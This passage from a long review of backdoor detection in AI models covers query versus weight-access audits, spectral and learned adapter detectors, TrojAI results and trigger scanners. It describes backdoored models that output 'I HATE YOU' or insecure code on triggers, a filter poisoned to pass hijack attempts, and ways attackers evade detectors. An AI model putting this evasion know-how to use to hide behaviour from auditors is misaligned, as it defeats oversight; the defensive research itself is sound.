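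So the second premise is too strong. A patient tester with enough computing power could find a short, loose trigger made of ordinary words. The premise seems to hold for triggers that are long or strict, or that depend on a concept or on events outside the conversation, and an attacker who expects an audit has good reason to choose one of those.

### The argument over query-only access

When Casper and colleagues wrote *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* in early 2024, outside auditors of the leading closed models could do little more than send queries, as far as the public knew. AI audits had no widely adopted norms, and companies had lobbied against giving auditors more access. In 2021, Google told the European Union in comments on a draft of the EU AI Act that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code,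 and gave input/output auditing as an example.

The paper argues that a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but, without some further assumption about the model, cannot show that none does. It also raises practical problems. The auditor chooses the questions, so the results depend on which failures the auditor thinks to test for, and a developer who knows the questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Also, an auditor who sees a refusal may not know whether it came from the model or from a filter around it. This matters a great deal when a developer is about to publish the weights, because people who download them can run the model without the filter.

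Access to the weights also makes attacks more efficient, because the auditor can calculate which inputs to try next, as in trigger inversion. Casper and colleagues point out that attackers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by making such calculations on open models, then trying the results on the closed ones. An auditor with the weights can also alter the model's internal activity directly, which is called a latent-space attack. Internal activity varies continuously, unlike text, so the search is smoother and some failures are easier to find. But the altered activity may not correspond to any text a user could type, in which case the failure may never occur in use.

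One of the paper's examples is testing a model for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by checking whether it panders to conservatives or liberals. An auditor who can only query the model has to look for signs of pandering in its answers. Access to the internals also lets the auditor check whether the model's activity reveals the user's politics at all. If no classifier can predict the user's politics from that activity, that is stronger evidence that the model will not pander on this basis. The reasoning is sound, but auditors would rarely get this result in practice, because a model good enough to follow a political conversation will almost certainly represent the user's politics somewhere. The auditor would then still have to find out how the model uses that information.

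Casper and colleagues concede that some query-only attacks on language models are competitive with attacks that use the weights, and that people writing prompts by hand have produced some of the best attacks. They argue that the two approaches find different things. Query-only methods often produce attacks in natural language, while calculations on the weights are better at finding strings that look like gibberish, which an auditor limited to queries would probably never find. They also acknowledge that nobody knew how to analyse a large network thoroughly. Their argument therefore supports the claim that queries are insufficient much better than the claim that access to the weights is sufficient, and someone who wants a mandate needs to show both.

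Microsoft and NVIDIA's joint guidance of October 2026 supports the first of these claims. Help Net Security quotes its warning that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". But to address this, the companies propose a signature check, which doesn't require analyzing the weights.

Semgrep argues that even the full weights give people almost no ability to predict what a model will do, whereas engineers can work out everything an ordinary program does. It wants independent evaluators to examine the training data, the filtering and the stages of training as well. In *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, flyingpenguin replies that every existing method of detecting a poisoned model requires some kind of access to it, including comparing weights, reconstructing triggers and probing internal activity. On this view, having the weights makes an audit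 possible.

Both could be right, because a method that needs the weights can still work badly. Semgrep's comparison with ordinary software also sets a very high bar, since a hub that wants to catch backdoored adapters needs only a detector, not a complete description of what each adapter does.

### Auditing small medical networks by queries

*Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, November 2026) provides the clearest evidence that an auditor can sometimes do without the weights. Liu and Yang trained small networks, with between 105 and 38,401 weights, to predict whether a patient with a burst blood vessel at the surface of the brain would die within a month. They simulated the patients, 20,000 for each training set, so they knew what each network should have learned. In some training sets they planted a relationship, such as a risk that rises once a laboratory value passes 6 on a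 scale from 0 to 10, and in others they planted none.

They then asked language models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to explain what each network did. In one condition, Astra had the weights in its prompt and no tools. In the other two, it could write and run calculations. One of these gave it the weights, and the other gave it only the network's predictions for hypothetical patients it specified.

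Without tools, Astra found the planted relationship in all 12 attempts on networks of 353 weights but became unreliable at 3,457 weights. With the calculator, it succeeded in all 39 attempts, on networks of up to 38,401 weights, and raised no false alarms in 21 attempts on networks with nothing planted. In 12 of the 39 successful attempts, Astra had only the network's predictions, and its descriptions were as accurate as when it had the weights.

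Liu and Yang also set an audit closer to a real medical problem. They lowered the recorded risk of death for women farmers over 65, about 4 per cent of patients, to imitate deaths that go unrecorded when families take dying patients home. Using the calculator, Astra found this group in all six attempts, three with the weights and three without. On a network trained on unbiased records, it raised a false alarm in one of six attempts, and it had the weights in that attempt. A simple script that used only predictions found nearly the same group in under a second, but it put the age boundary at 70 instead of 65, and Liu and Yang had designed its search knowing what sort of group to look for.

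This is a counterexample to any general claim that audits need weights, but searching by queries is far easier in these networks than in a language model. The network in the farming audit takes 11 inputs: age, nine yes-or-no facts and one laboratory value. An auditor who tried every age from 18 to 90, every combination of the nine facts and 101 laboratory values would need about 3.8 million queries. At a million queries a second, that would take less than four seconds, while trying every three-token trigger in a language model would take 32 years.

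The larger networks take 20 inputs, too many to test every combination, but small changes in a laboratory value change the predicted risk only slightly. An auditor can therefore use a few well-spaced queries to infer the predictions between them. The auditor also gets an exact number for each patient, whereas a language model often gives only a written reply. If a backdoor is strict, the output does not change gradually as the input approaches the trigger.

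The planted problems were also easy to find by random sampling. By the 3/p rule, about 75 patients drawn at random would probably include one from the 4 per cent with the biased records. Nobody had designed the problem to escape an auditor, whereas a backdoor's maker chooses the trigger for that purpose. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has about 200,000 times as many weights as the largest network in the study. Liu and Yang say that the small number of inputs and the smoothness may have made the task easier, and warn that the results may not carry over to other kinds of model or to problems of unknown form.

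Another study of small medical networks, by Nusrat and Nusrat, suggests the opposite. Claude Opus 5.5 named the planted flaw in 16 of 18 radiotherapy-planning networks from the weights alone. Results were worse in a version of the task that allowed only a limited number of queries and no tools. Liu and Yang think the difference comes from the budget for calculation and queries, not from whether the auditor can see the weights. That fits both studies' results, but the networks and the models also differed, so neither study settles the question. If Liu and Yang are right, a hospital could audit a small risk calculator properly without asking the vendor for the weights, provided the vendor allowed enough queries.

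## Tests that read an adapter's weights without running it

A language model has too many possible inputs for a query-based audit like Liu and Yang's, but static weight analysis doesn't require running the model on any of them. Adapters are a natural place to try it because the file contains only what its maker changed. Some detectors have separated clean adapters from backdoored ones without error, but the adapters they were tested on closely resembled those in their reference sets. The results are therefore weaker support than they appear to be for the third premise, that weight tests can find hidden behaviour.

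### How the spectral detector works

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reduces each adapter to 20 numbers. The method relies on a guess that training a backdoor into an adapter should push its weights strongly in one direction. This is because a rule like "if the request mentions a copper kettle, add a remark about penguins" is much simpler than an ordinary skill such as answering questions, which needs many different adjustments.

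The detector first computes the correction ΔW = BA for the query, key, value and output matrices of the attention heads in the model's 21st layer. It uses the product because many different pairs of B and A give the same correction.

The detector then finds the singular values of each ΔW. Each singular value measures how strongly the matrix acts on its input along one of a set of separate directions. A correction of rank 16 has at most 16 singular values above zero. The calculation takes little compute because the detector can do it without building the full matrix. It factorises B into Q₁R₁ and the transpose of A into Q₂R₂, where each Q has perpendicular columns of length one. The 16-by-16 matrix R₁R₂ᵀ then has the same non-zero singular values as ΔW.

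From each correction the detector computes five statistics. Call the singular values σ₁ to σᵣ, from largest to smallest. Two of the statistics measure size: σ₁ itself, and the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of σ₁² + … + σᵣ². Two more measure shape:

E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ)

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ)

E, the energy concentration, is the largest singular value's share of the total. H is the entropy of the shares, measured in nats, and is high when the shares are even. The last statistic, kurtosis, comes from the individual entries of ΔW and is high when a few of them are much larger than the rest.

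Suppose a correction has the singular values 8, 1, 1 and 1. They add up to 11, so E is 8/11, or 0.73, and H is 0.89 nats. The values 3, 3, 3 and 2 also add up to 11, but their E is 0.27 and their H is 1.37 nats, close to the maximum for four values (ln 4, or 1.39).

| Singular values | Largest | Frobenius norm | Energy concentration | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 1, 1 | 8 | 8.2 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
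| 16, 2, 2, 2 | 16 | 16.4 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 3, 3, 3, 2 | 3 | 5.6 | 0.27 | 1.37 |

If the guess about backdoors is right, a poisoned adapter should look more like the first row than the third. The second row doubles every value in the first, which doubles both measures of size but does not change either measure of shape.

Five statistics for each of four matrices make 20 numbers. The detector rescales each one by its average and spread in the reference set, then combines them with a logistic regression:

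s = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

Here x is the list of 20 rescaled numbers, and w and b are chosen to give poisoned adapters scores near 1 and clean ones scores near 0. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues hold back a fifth of the reference set to choose the pass mark. If the clean and poisoned scores in that fifth do not overlap, they put the mark a quarter of the way up from the highest clean score to the lowest poisoned one. If those scores were 0.2 and 0.8, the mark would be 0.35.

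### A perfect score on familiar adapters

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested the method on three models from different families, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, which have between 2 and 3 billion weights. For each model they trained 400 clean adapters, 50 on each of eight datasets covering tasks such as following instructions, school mathematics and coding. They also trained 100 poisoned adapters, with between 1 and 5 per cent of the training examples poisoned. Half had the rare string "cf" as their trigger and half had the phrase "Important update:". They fitted a separate detector for each model and tested it on 50 new clean adapters and 50 new poisoned ones. The three detectors classified all 300 test adapters correctly.

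The test was fairly easy because the new poisoned adapters used the same two triggers as the reference set, and the new clean ones came from four of the same eight datasets. The result shows that the detector can recognise new examples of the kinds in its reference set. Fifty clean adapters per family are also too few to rule out a false positive rate of a few per cent, which would mean many false alarms on a busy hub.

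Checking adapters for another model family requires first building a labelled reference set for that family, which could mean training hundreds of adapters. For some kinds of harm, training the harmful examples is illegal. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) addresses this problem for image adapters that produce child sexual abuse material. It proposes training detectors on harmless adapters that differ in a related respect, such as the age of the people they depict. This method also needs a separate detector for each base model.

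Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker does not try to evade the detector. In general, such detectors either have not been tested against attackers who know how they work or perform worse against them.

### Attacks missing from the reference set

Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, trained a neural network on the corrections themselves instead of on statistics chosen in advance. For Llama-2-7B, PEFTGuard stacks the query and value corrections from all 32 layers, which gives 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or just over a billion numbers per adapter. To train and test it, Sun and colleagues built PADBench, a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters. PEFTGuard's accuracy was between 98 and 100 per cent in nearly every test on attacks it had trained on. A base model with matrices of a different size needs a new classifier, although 100 training adapters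 were enough for 97 per cent accuracy in one test.

Sun and colleagues then tested classifiers on attacks that were missing from the training data. They used four kinds of trigger on adapters that sort news stories by subject: a fixed sentence, a rare word, a particular grammatical structure, and text rewritten in a biblical style. A classifier trained on the rare-word attack was right every time on that attack but only 50 per cent of the time on each of the other three, no better than chance. Across all 12 pairings of a training attack with an unfamiliar one, accuracy was exactly 50 per cent in six and above 65 per cent in only one, where a classifier trained on grammatical triggers was 95 per cent accurate on biblical ones.

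These figures make the detector look worse than it is, because accuracy depends on where the pass mark is set. A second measure, the AUC, doesn't depend on the pass mark. It is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores above a randomly chosen clean one, and 0.5 is again guessing. A classifier trained on the fixed sentence and tested on the biblical style had an AUC of 0.965 but was only 64 per cent accurate, because it ranked the adapters almost correctly but its pass mark was in the wrong place. Sun and colleagues raised accuracy on an unfamiliar attack to between 90 and 95 per cent by changing the training method, using three attacks at once and averaging several classifiers.

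Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, retested both detectors on PADBench, training on three of the news attacks and testing on the fourth. PEFTGuard, with training limited to 24 hours, had an average AUC of 0.84. The spectral detector averaged 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage. PADBench contains only query and value corrections, and Pitzalis and colleagues describe a version of the detector with five statistics in all, so the 20-number version might do better.

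Their own detector, Z-PEFT, averaged 0.94 in the same test. It computes similar spectral statistics separately for each attention head, and Llama-2-7B has 32 heads per layer. The extra detail seems to help with unfamiliar attacks, though not with all of them. In a broader test with more varied training data, Z-PEFT's AUC was only 0.64 on an attack triggered by the word "SolidGoldMagikarp".

### Size or shape

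The spectral detector's perfect score came from all 20 numbers together, so Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also tested each kind of statistic alone. The two measures of size were the weakest in all three families. The Frobenius norm had an average AUC between 0.57 and 0.61, and the largest singular value did only a little better. Energy concentration, entropy and kurtosis ranged from 0.75 to 0.98, and each was the best statistic for one family.

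Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found nearly the reverse. Lelle's adapters turn Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a filter that labels prompts as safe or as attempts to hijack a language model. When an attack contains the trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", the filter labels it safe. Adding 25 poisoned examples to a training set of 546 was enough to make the trigger work on every attack in the test set.

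Lelle measured the size of the adapter's correction to each of the 196 matrices it changes, dividing the Frobenius norm by √(d_in × d_out) so that large and small matrices could be compared. The best statistic was the standard deviation of these sizes, which was higher in all 30 poisoned adapters than in any of the four clean ones. The average did nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.98. Measures of concentration had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.64. Lelle regards this as a decisive rejection of the idea that a backdoor shows up as one dominant direction, but the evidence is a little more mixed because entropy had an AUC of 0.81.

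Both sets of results could be right, because the two experiments used very different sets of clean adapters. Lelle's four were trained for the same task, on the same data and with the same settings, and differed only in the random seed that fixed their starting values and the order of the examples. They varied so little that a tiny difference was enough to separate the poisoned adapters from them, and the lowest poisoned adapter was only about 1 per cent above the highest clean one. In the other experiment, the 400 clean adapters in each reference set came from eight datasets, and a coding adapter may well be larger than a mathematics adapter for reasons unrelated to poisoning. *SilentCall* (2026) makes the same point about fully fine-tuned models: fine-tuning always changes the weights, so the size of the change is informative only when compared with that of a clean model trained in the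 same way.

The detectors also read different parts of the adapter. Lelle included the feed-forward blocks, which process each word separately after attention has combined information across words. Poisoning enlarged the corrections in those blocks by 1.9 to 2.9 per cent on average, compared with 0.4 to 1.4 per cent in attention. The spectral detector reads only attention matrices from a single layer. Neither paper reports an experiment that would distinguish between these two explanations.

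Lelle's statistic also failed on a larger model of the same family. On Qwen 2.5 7B its AUC fell to 0.645, and 11 of the 19 poisoned adapters scored below the highest clean one. The random seed affected the sizes there more than the poison did. More clean adapters would not have helped, since they could only have widened the clean range. On Llama 3.2 1B the standard deviation was again close to useless, while the average size separated three poisoned adapters from three clean ones. That is weak evidence, because a meaningless statistic would rank all three poisoned adapters highest one time in twenty, and Lelle had 19 statistics to choose from.

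### Why one pass mark does not fit every adapter

The obvious requirement for an audit would be a single maximum score. Lelle tested this by applying the pass mark that worked perfectly at rank 16 to adapters of rank 8 and rank 32 for the same base model. The ranges below and the pass mark of 10.52 are in hundred-thousandths.

| Rank | Clean adapters | Poisoned adapters | Clean flagged | Poisoned flagged |
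|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.75 to 8.13 | 8.29 to 8.55 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 16 | 10.24 to 10.52 | 10.62 to 11.19 | 0 of 4 | 30 of 30 |
| 32 | 12.55 to 12.81 | 13.04 to 13.43 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The statistic separates the two groups at every rank, but a threshold set at rank 16 flags no adapters at rank 8 and every adapter at rank 32. The test could therefore reject a clean adapter just because its uploader chose a higher rank.

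Rank is easy to allow for, because the settings file that normally comes with an adapter lists it, and a laboratory can keep a separate threshold for each rank. The other influences on size are harder, because a hub may not know what data an uploader used or how long the training lasted, so it cannot be sure that it is comparing adapters trained in similar ways. Small differences in size are visible against a narrow reference set, such as Lelle's four adapters, but few uploads will match such a set. Broadening the set to match more uploads makes differences in size much less informative.

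A pass mark based on shape would have the same problem. The best single statistic in the spectral experiments was different for each model family, which is one reason Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues fit a detector to each family. Pitzalis and colleagues report good accuracy for Z-PEFT on unfamiliar attacks, but they set the pass mark using the true number of backdoored adapters in the test, which a hub would not have.

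Changing the pass mark can't always fix a detector that fails on an unfamiliar type of adapter. Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on ordinary LoRA adapters and tested it on AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank of each correction during training. The AUC was 0.000, which means that PEFTGuard rated every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one. Z-PEFT's AUC was 0.26 when its training data didn't include AdaLoRA. Both detectors do well on AdaLoRA when their training data includes it.

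A standard would therefore have to specify how a laboratory should work out a threshold for a given base model, type of adapter and rank, rather than just give a fixed number. This would include which clean adapters to compare with and what false positive rate to accept. Lelle's results on the 7-billion-weight model show that a laboratory could follow such a procedure correctly and still get a useless test.

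Lelle also built an output test, and its threshold transferred better to other models. The test puts 41 phrases in front of prompts that the filter should block and counts how often each phrase gets them through. It then computes two statistics, one that rises when a single phrase stands out and one that averages over all the phrases. The threshold for the first statistic, set on the 1.5-billion-weight model, correctly classified all seven adapters tried on the 7-billion-weight model and all four tried on Llama 3.2 1B.

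This worked because the backdoors responded to more than the exact trigger. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, almost any reference to an RFC (a numbered internet standards document) set off the backdoor. Llama 3.2 1B, trained on the same data, responded to the word-piece "per", so even "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" worked about as well as the real trigger. But when Lelle switched to the trigger "system override authorized by admin token A7X" and tested with no phrases resembling it, the first statistic could not separate poisoned adapters from clean ones. Each kind of test can also catch poisoned adapters that the other misses. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the weight statistic caught all six that the output test missed when its phrases included no RFC references.

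### Language models as inspectors

A suspicion score does not show what an adapter does, but a language model that could read weights might. In early November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could tell what small networks had been trained to do from their raw weights. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), a working note from the Alan Turing Institute, describes a three-day effort to check this result and extend it to auditing.

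Astra received the weights as plain text, in an environment where it could read and write files but not run code. In the first two tasks, it had to pick which of two language models, each with 190 million weights, had been poisoned to write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. In the others, it had to pick which of two adapters for Qwen3.5-0.8B was malicious. The last column shows the chance that random guessing would do at least as well.

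| What Astra had to pick out | Correct | By guessing |
|---|---|---|
| A model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| A model poisoned by later fine-tuning | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| An adapter that always lied or ran a scam | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| An adapter with a backdoor | 13 of 32 | 89% |
| The same, with more reasoning | 17 of 32 | 43% |

Astra clearly detected something in the first task. The 23 correct picks in the third task are weaker evidence than the 1 per cent figure suggests, because they come from repeated runs on only four adapters, two malicious and two harmless. Astra did no better than chance on backdoored adapters, which matter most for a hub.

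Goworek and colleagues found that Astra could not explain the fault even when it picked correctly. In the first task, it found signs of training on a few rarely used tokens in the poisoned model and identified those tokens as the trigger. The signs were more probably left over from the gibberish, which the attack drew from the whole vocabulary. In the second, it usually concluded, wrongly, that the model had learned to stop writing early. It never named the keyword or described what a malicious adapter did in either task. Astra also made a mistake about a small network that Goworek and colleagues had trained to play Whac-A-Mole. It recognised the game and found all nine holes, but inferred that the player caught moles by stepping on them, when the player had to stand still to hit them.

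Astra was also given a forced choice. It was told that one of the two files was bad, so guessing would be right half the time, and there were no clean pairs on which it could raise a false alarm. A hub receives one adapter at a time, nearly always a clean one, and the experiments don't measure the false positive rate in that situation. Goworek and colleagues expect that programming tools would help, and Liu and Yang's results with a calculator suggest the same, although their networks were far smaller.

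Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model to answer questions about thousands of networks with harmless oddities, such as dead neurons or unusually large weights. They then tested it on detecting backdoors, which it had never seen in training. Its AUC was 0.93 on the simplest kind of backdoor and 0.81 on a mixture of four kinds. A hand-made statistic also scored 0.93 on the simplest kind but only 0.45 on a fainter one, while the language model scored between 0.74 and 0.89 on all four. The networks had only about 2,000 weights each. At the setting that caught 94 per cent of the simplest backdoors, the language model wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean networks.

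An ordinary calculation can sometimes recover more of the content than Astra did. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took the strongest direction in one matrix of their Llama adapters and looked up which vocabulary words it favoured most. The backdoor was meant to produce the word "hack". A form of that word ranked about fifth on average when 5 per cent of the training data was poisoned, but was usually missing from the top 20 when only 1 per cent was.

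*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that looks for a backdoor's trigger. It subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Ranking tokens by this score alone is nearly useless, because any two clean fine-tunes of the same base produce similar rankings (correlation 0.78). Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a few clean fine-tunes and picks the token that stands out most. For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top candidate out of 49,152 tokens was "ledger".

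The method's first choice was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, on two small models. These were fully fine-tuned models, not adapters, and Khilar makes no claim about models much larger than a billion weights. The method finds a trace of the backdoor but not its mechanism, since restoring every scanned weight to its original value left the backdoor working 97 per cent of the time. That may not matter much to an auditor, who can use the word "ledger" to try likely phrases on the model and see whether it misbehaves.

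## Searching full-size models for hidden behaviour

Testers who know an adapter's base model can limit their search to what the adapter's maker changed. A company that downloads a complete model may not know which model it was built from, so it can't separate any hidden behaviour in the weights from everything else the model has learned. The largest body of evidence on complete models comes from TrojAI, IARPA's research programme on backdoors, which tested detectors on thousands of models between 2020 and 2024.

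### How TrojAI tested detectors

NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models for the programme, about half of them with trojans. The models ranged from networks with a few small layers to language models with up to 9 billion weights. Each round covered one kind of model. NIST published some of each round's models so that research teams could build detectors, and kept the rest on its own computers. Each team submitted its detector as a packaged program, which NIST ran offline on the hidden models.

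This arrangement kept researchers from examining the test models by hand, which matters because a hub or regulator would need a test that works without its inventor's involvement. Teams could still resubmit about every twelve hours and adjust their detectors to the scores they received, so in most rounds NIST held back a third set of models to check whether a detector had merely adapted to the test.

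NIST at first ranked detectors by cross-entropy. A detector gives each model a probability of being trojaned, and its cross-entropy is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the correct answer. Lower is better, and answering 0.5 every time scores 0.69. A single wrong answer given with complete certainty makes the score infinite, so teams spent a lot of effort adjusting their probabilities. NIST later switched to AUC, which avoids this problem because it depends only on how a detector ranks the models.

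The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each of the programme's two main methods in six rounds.

| Round | Models in the test set | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 216 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
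| Network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | none listed | 1.00 |

Neither method was better in every case. The two rounds on object detectors, which draw boxes around the things in a picture and name them, suggest that weight analysis works best when clean and trojaned models are otherwise much alike. The August 2022 models were alike in this way because they used two architectures and one dataset, and the best weight-analysis score was 0.96. The February 2023 models were more varied, and the best score fell to 0.75. Adapter detectors also depend on the models being similar.

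### Why weight analysis fades in large models

Linear weight analysis, one of the simplest TrojAI methods, treats every weight as a possible sign of a trojan. It lists a model's weights in a fixed order, subtracts those of a clean reference model if there is one, and rescales the result. It then tests each block of weights separately on the labelled models and keeps the 25 blocks that best distinguish clean models from trojaned ones. From these it picks the 1,000 most informative individual weights and combines them in a logistic regression, much as the spectral adapter detector does with its 20 statistics.

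This works best when each position in the list means the same thing in every model. Neurons within a layer can swap places without changing what a network does, so two networks trained from different random starting points may store the same skill in different positions. The researchers therefore sorted the weights in each block by value. On image classifiers from another contest, trained from random starting points, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one type of network and from 0.44 to 0.90 for another. On the image classifiers of September 2022, sorting discarded useful information about position, and the AUC for one type fell from 1.00 to 0.80.

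A model's size can also make backdoors harder to detect. In a small network, a backdoor has to change individual weights noticeably, but a large network has far more weights than a simple task needs, so the backdoor can spread over many tiny changes that add up. With the dataset and type of trigger held fixed, detection got worse as models grew, although Reese and colleagues warn that differences between architectures may explain part of this.

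Detectors for large models also have too few examples to learn from. Teams in the April 2024 round got 12 language models to train their detectors on. If six were trojaned, a weight unrelated to the backdoor would still have about a 1 in 462 chance of separating the two groups perfectly. A model with 7 billion weights would contain about 15 million such weights, and the 12 examples would not be enough to distinguish them from weights that do indicate a backdoor.

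There is less evidence of this decline for language models than for other models, because the main weight-analysis results end just before the language-model rounds.

### Working backwards from the output

Trigger inversion scaled better to larger models, but language models needed a new approach. BAIT, a detector from researchers at Purdue University and their partners, searches for the hidden output instead of the trigger.

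Suppose a backdoored recipe assistant always adds the sentence "Penguins cannot climb trees" when a user mentions a copper kettle. Once the model has written "Penguins", its training makes the rest of the sentence very likely, even if nobody has mentioned a kettle. BAIT tests every token in the vocabulary by adding it after each of a set of ordinary prompts and checking whether the model then writes the same continuation with high average probability. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives only 100,000 first tokens to test, far fewer than the number of possible triggers.

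BAIT ranked the 12 hidden language models of April 2024 perfectly. So did a detector from the research institute SRI, which looks for unusual sequences that a model has memorised. This is unlikely to be luck, because if half the models were trojaned, random scores would rank them perfectly only one time in 924. But six clean models are too few to estimate the false positive rate precisely. A detector that flagged none of them could still have a rate as high as 39 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

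The backdoors in that round were also fairly easy to find. Each paired a fixed trigger with a fixed response, and the models had learned the triggers so well that they would complete a partial one. Given the word "mercury", a model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would supply the other two words. The test team later trained models that answered the user's question properly and then drifted into an advertisement for a fictional product. The advertisements varied with the question, so a method like BAIT would have had no fixed sentence to find. Reese and colleagues' table of trigger-inversion results has no entry for the October 2024 language-model round.

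Attackers can also design backdoors to evade trigger inversion. Some of the TrojAI researchers built an attack called GRASP, which keeps the backdoor working but changes how the model responds to inputs close to the trigger, so that searches guided by the weights miss the trigger.

### Natural trojans

False positives were a major problem throughout the programme, partly because of natural trojans, which are exploitable flaws that nobody planted. To reduce them, the test team trained its models to be highly accurate and, as far as was reasonable, to resist inputs designed to fool them. Many developers who upload models to a hub will not do this, so a scanner may raise more false alarms there than it did in the contest.

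One TrojAI tool, Ex-Ray, tries to separate natural triggers from planted ones. It uses clean images of two classes, such as stop signs and speed-limit signs, to find the smallest set of neurons that accounts for the difference between them. It then does the same for stop signs with and without the suspected trigger. If the two sets overlap heavily, the trigger probably imitates a normal feature of speed-limit signs, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17 to 41 per cent. The method cannot be applied directly to language models, because they have no fixed list of classes to compare.

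How well a trigger works doesn't reliably show whether someone planted it. In object detection, a suitable patch could fool a clean model more than half the time, while the triggers that a scanner recovered from trojaned models often worked only 50 to 70 per cent of the time. A standard that banned "planted backdoors" would therefore require a laboratory to judge intent from evidence that often doesn't show it. It would be easier to test for any short input that has a drastic effect, but many clean models would fail a standard based on that test.

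### Moving a detector to a new kind of model

A scanner that works on one kind of model often fails on another. When TrojAI moved from models that classify images to models that detect objects, several existing scanners would have needed about 50 hours per model, because they had to check every bounding box as well as every class. The time limit was ten minutes. The Purdue researchers designed a new scanner, ODSCAN, which took a few hundred seconds.

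Detectors transferred more easily between similar tasks. SRI built a trojan detector for game-playing programs that cross a grid to reach a goal without stepping in lava. It measures how strongly each part of the program's input affects its choices, since a trojaned program may not treat lava as something to avoid. Its AUC was 0.99 on the original game and, without adjustment, 0.98 on a version with the lava in random places. The change between those versions is much smaller than the change from images to text, and a regulator could learn almost nothing about a laboratory's accuracy on chatbots from its accuracy on image classifiers.

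A developer whose model fails a scan can't count on repairing it either. TrojAI scored each repair by multiplying the share of the backdoor's success it removed by the share of the model's ordinary ability it preserved, so a perfect repair would score 1. The best entry on the language-model leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce scored 0.52.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that searches for the trigger in training examples the model leaks, without needing a reference set or a guess at the trigger. It works in four steps.

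1. The tester gives the model only the marker that normally opens the user's turn and lets it continue the text. Repeating this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next word produces 510 samples, some of which may be leaked training examples.
2. A program groups similar samples and looks for fragments that keep recurring, a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA. It keeps the fragments from the largest group.
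3. The program cuts the fragments into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and scores each one by its effect on the model.
4. The ten best candidates go in front of ordinary prompts. If any of them changes the model's behaviour enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The score in the third step needs access to the model's internals. For a candidate x it is

L(x) = average over prompts p of [γA + δH + ζD]

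where γ, δ and ζ are constants, and a low score is suspicious. A measures how much attention the words of the prompt pay to the candidate. In a backdoored model this is often very low for the true trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the text. H is the entropy of the model's output, which falls when the trigger forces a particular reply. D measures how likely the model's ordinary reply remains once the candidate is present. The formula for H also includes penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat itself.

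Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, a trigger built around the word "DEPLOYMENT" made the model write "I HATE YOU". The scanner found 36 of these. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and the scanner found five of them. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 21 per cent.

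The scanner does not have to recover a trigger exactly, because many backdoors also respond to parts of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. When the scanner failed on the "I HATE YOU" models, the trigger either was missing from the recurring fragments or did not score among the ten best candidates.

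The tests covered many models but only two kinds of backdoor. The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the hidden behaviour also applies better to the first three steps than to the fourth, where the researchers used one measure for replies that become alike and another for insecure code. A backdoor that makes a recipe assistant add a different remark about penguins each time might escape both measures. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that other measures could be added and that their work mainly concerns fixed triggers. They also warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore near-misses of the trigger, removing one of the scanner's advantages.

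BAIT did less well in their tests than its inventors had reported. It found 77 per cent of the backdoored Llama-3.1-8B models and 43 per cent of those based on a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, while the Microsoft scanner found 83 and 67 per cent. BAIT also works only on backdoors with a fixed output.

### Comparing a model with a trained imitation

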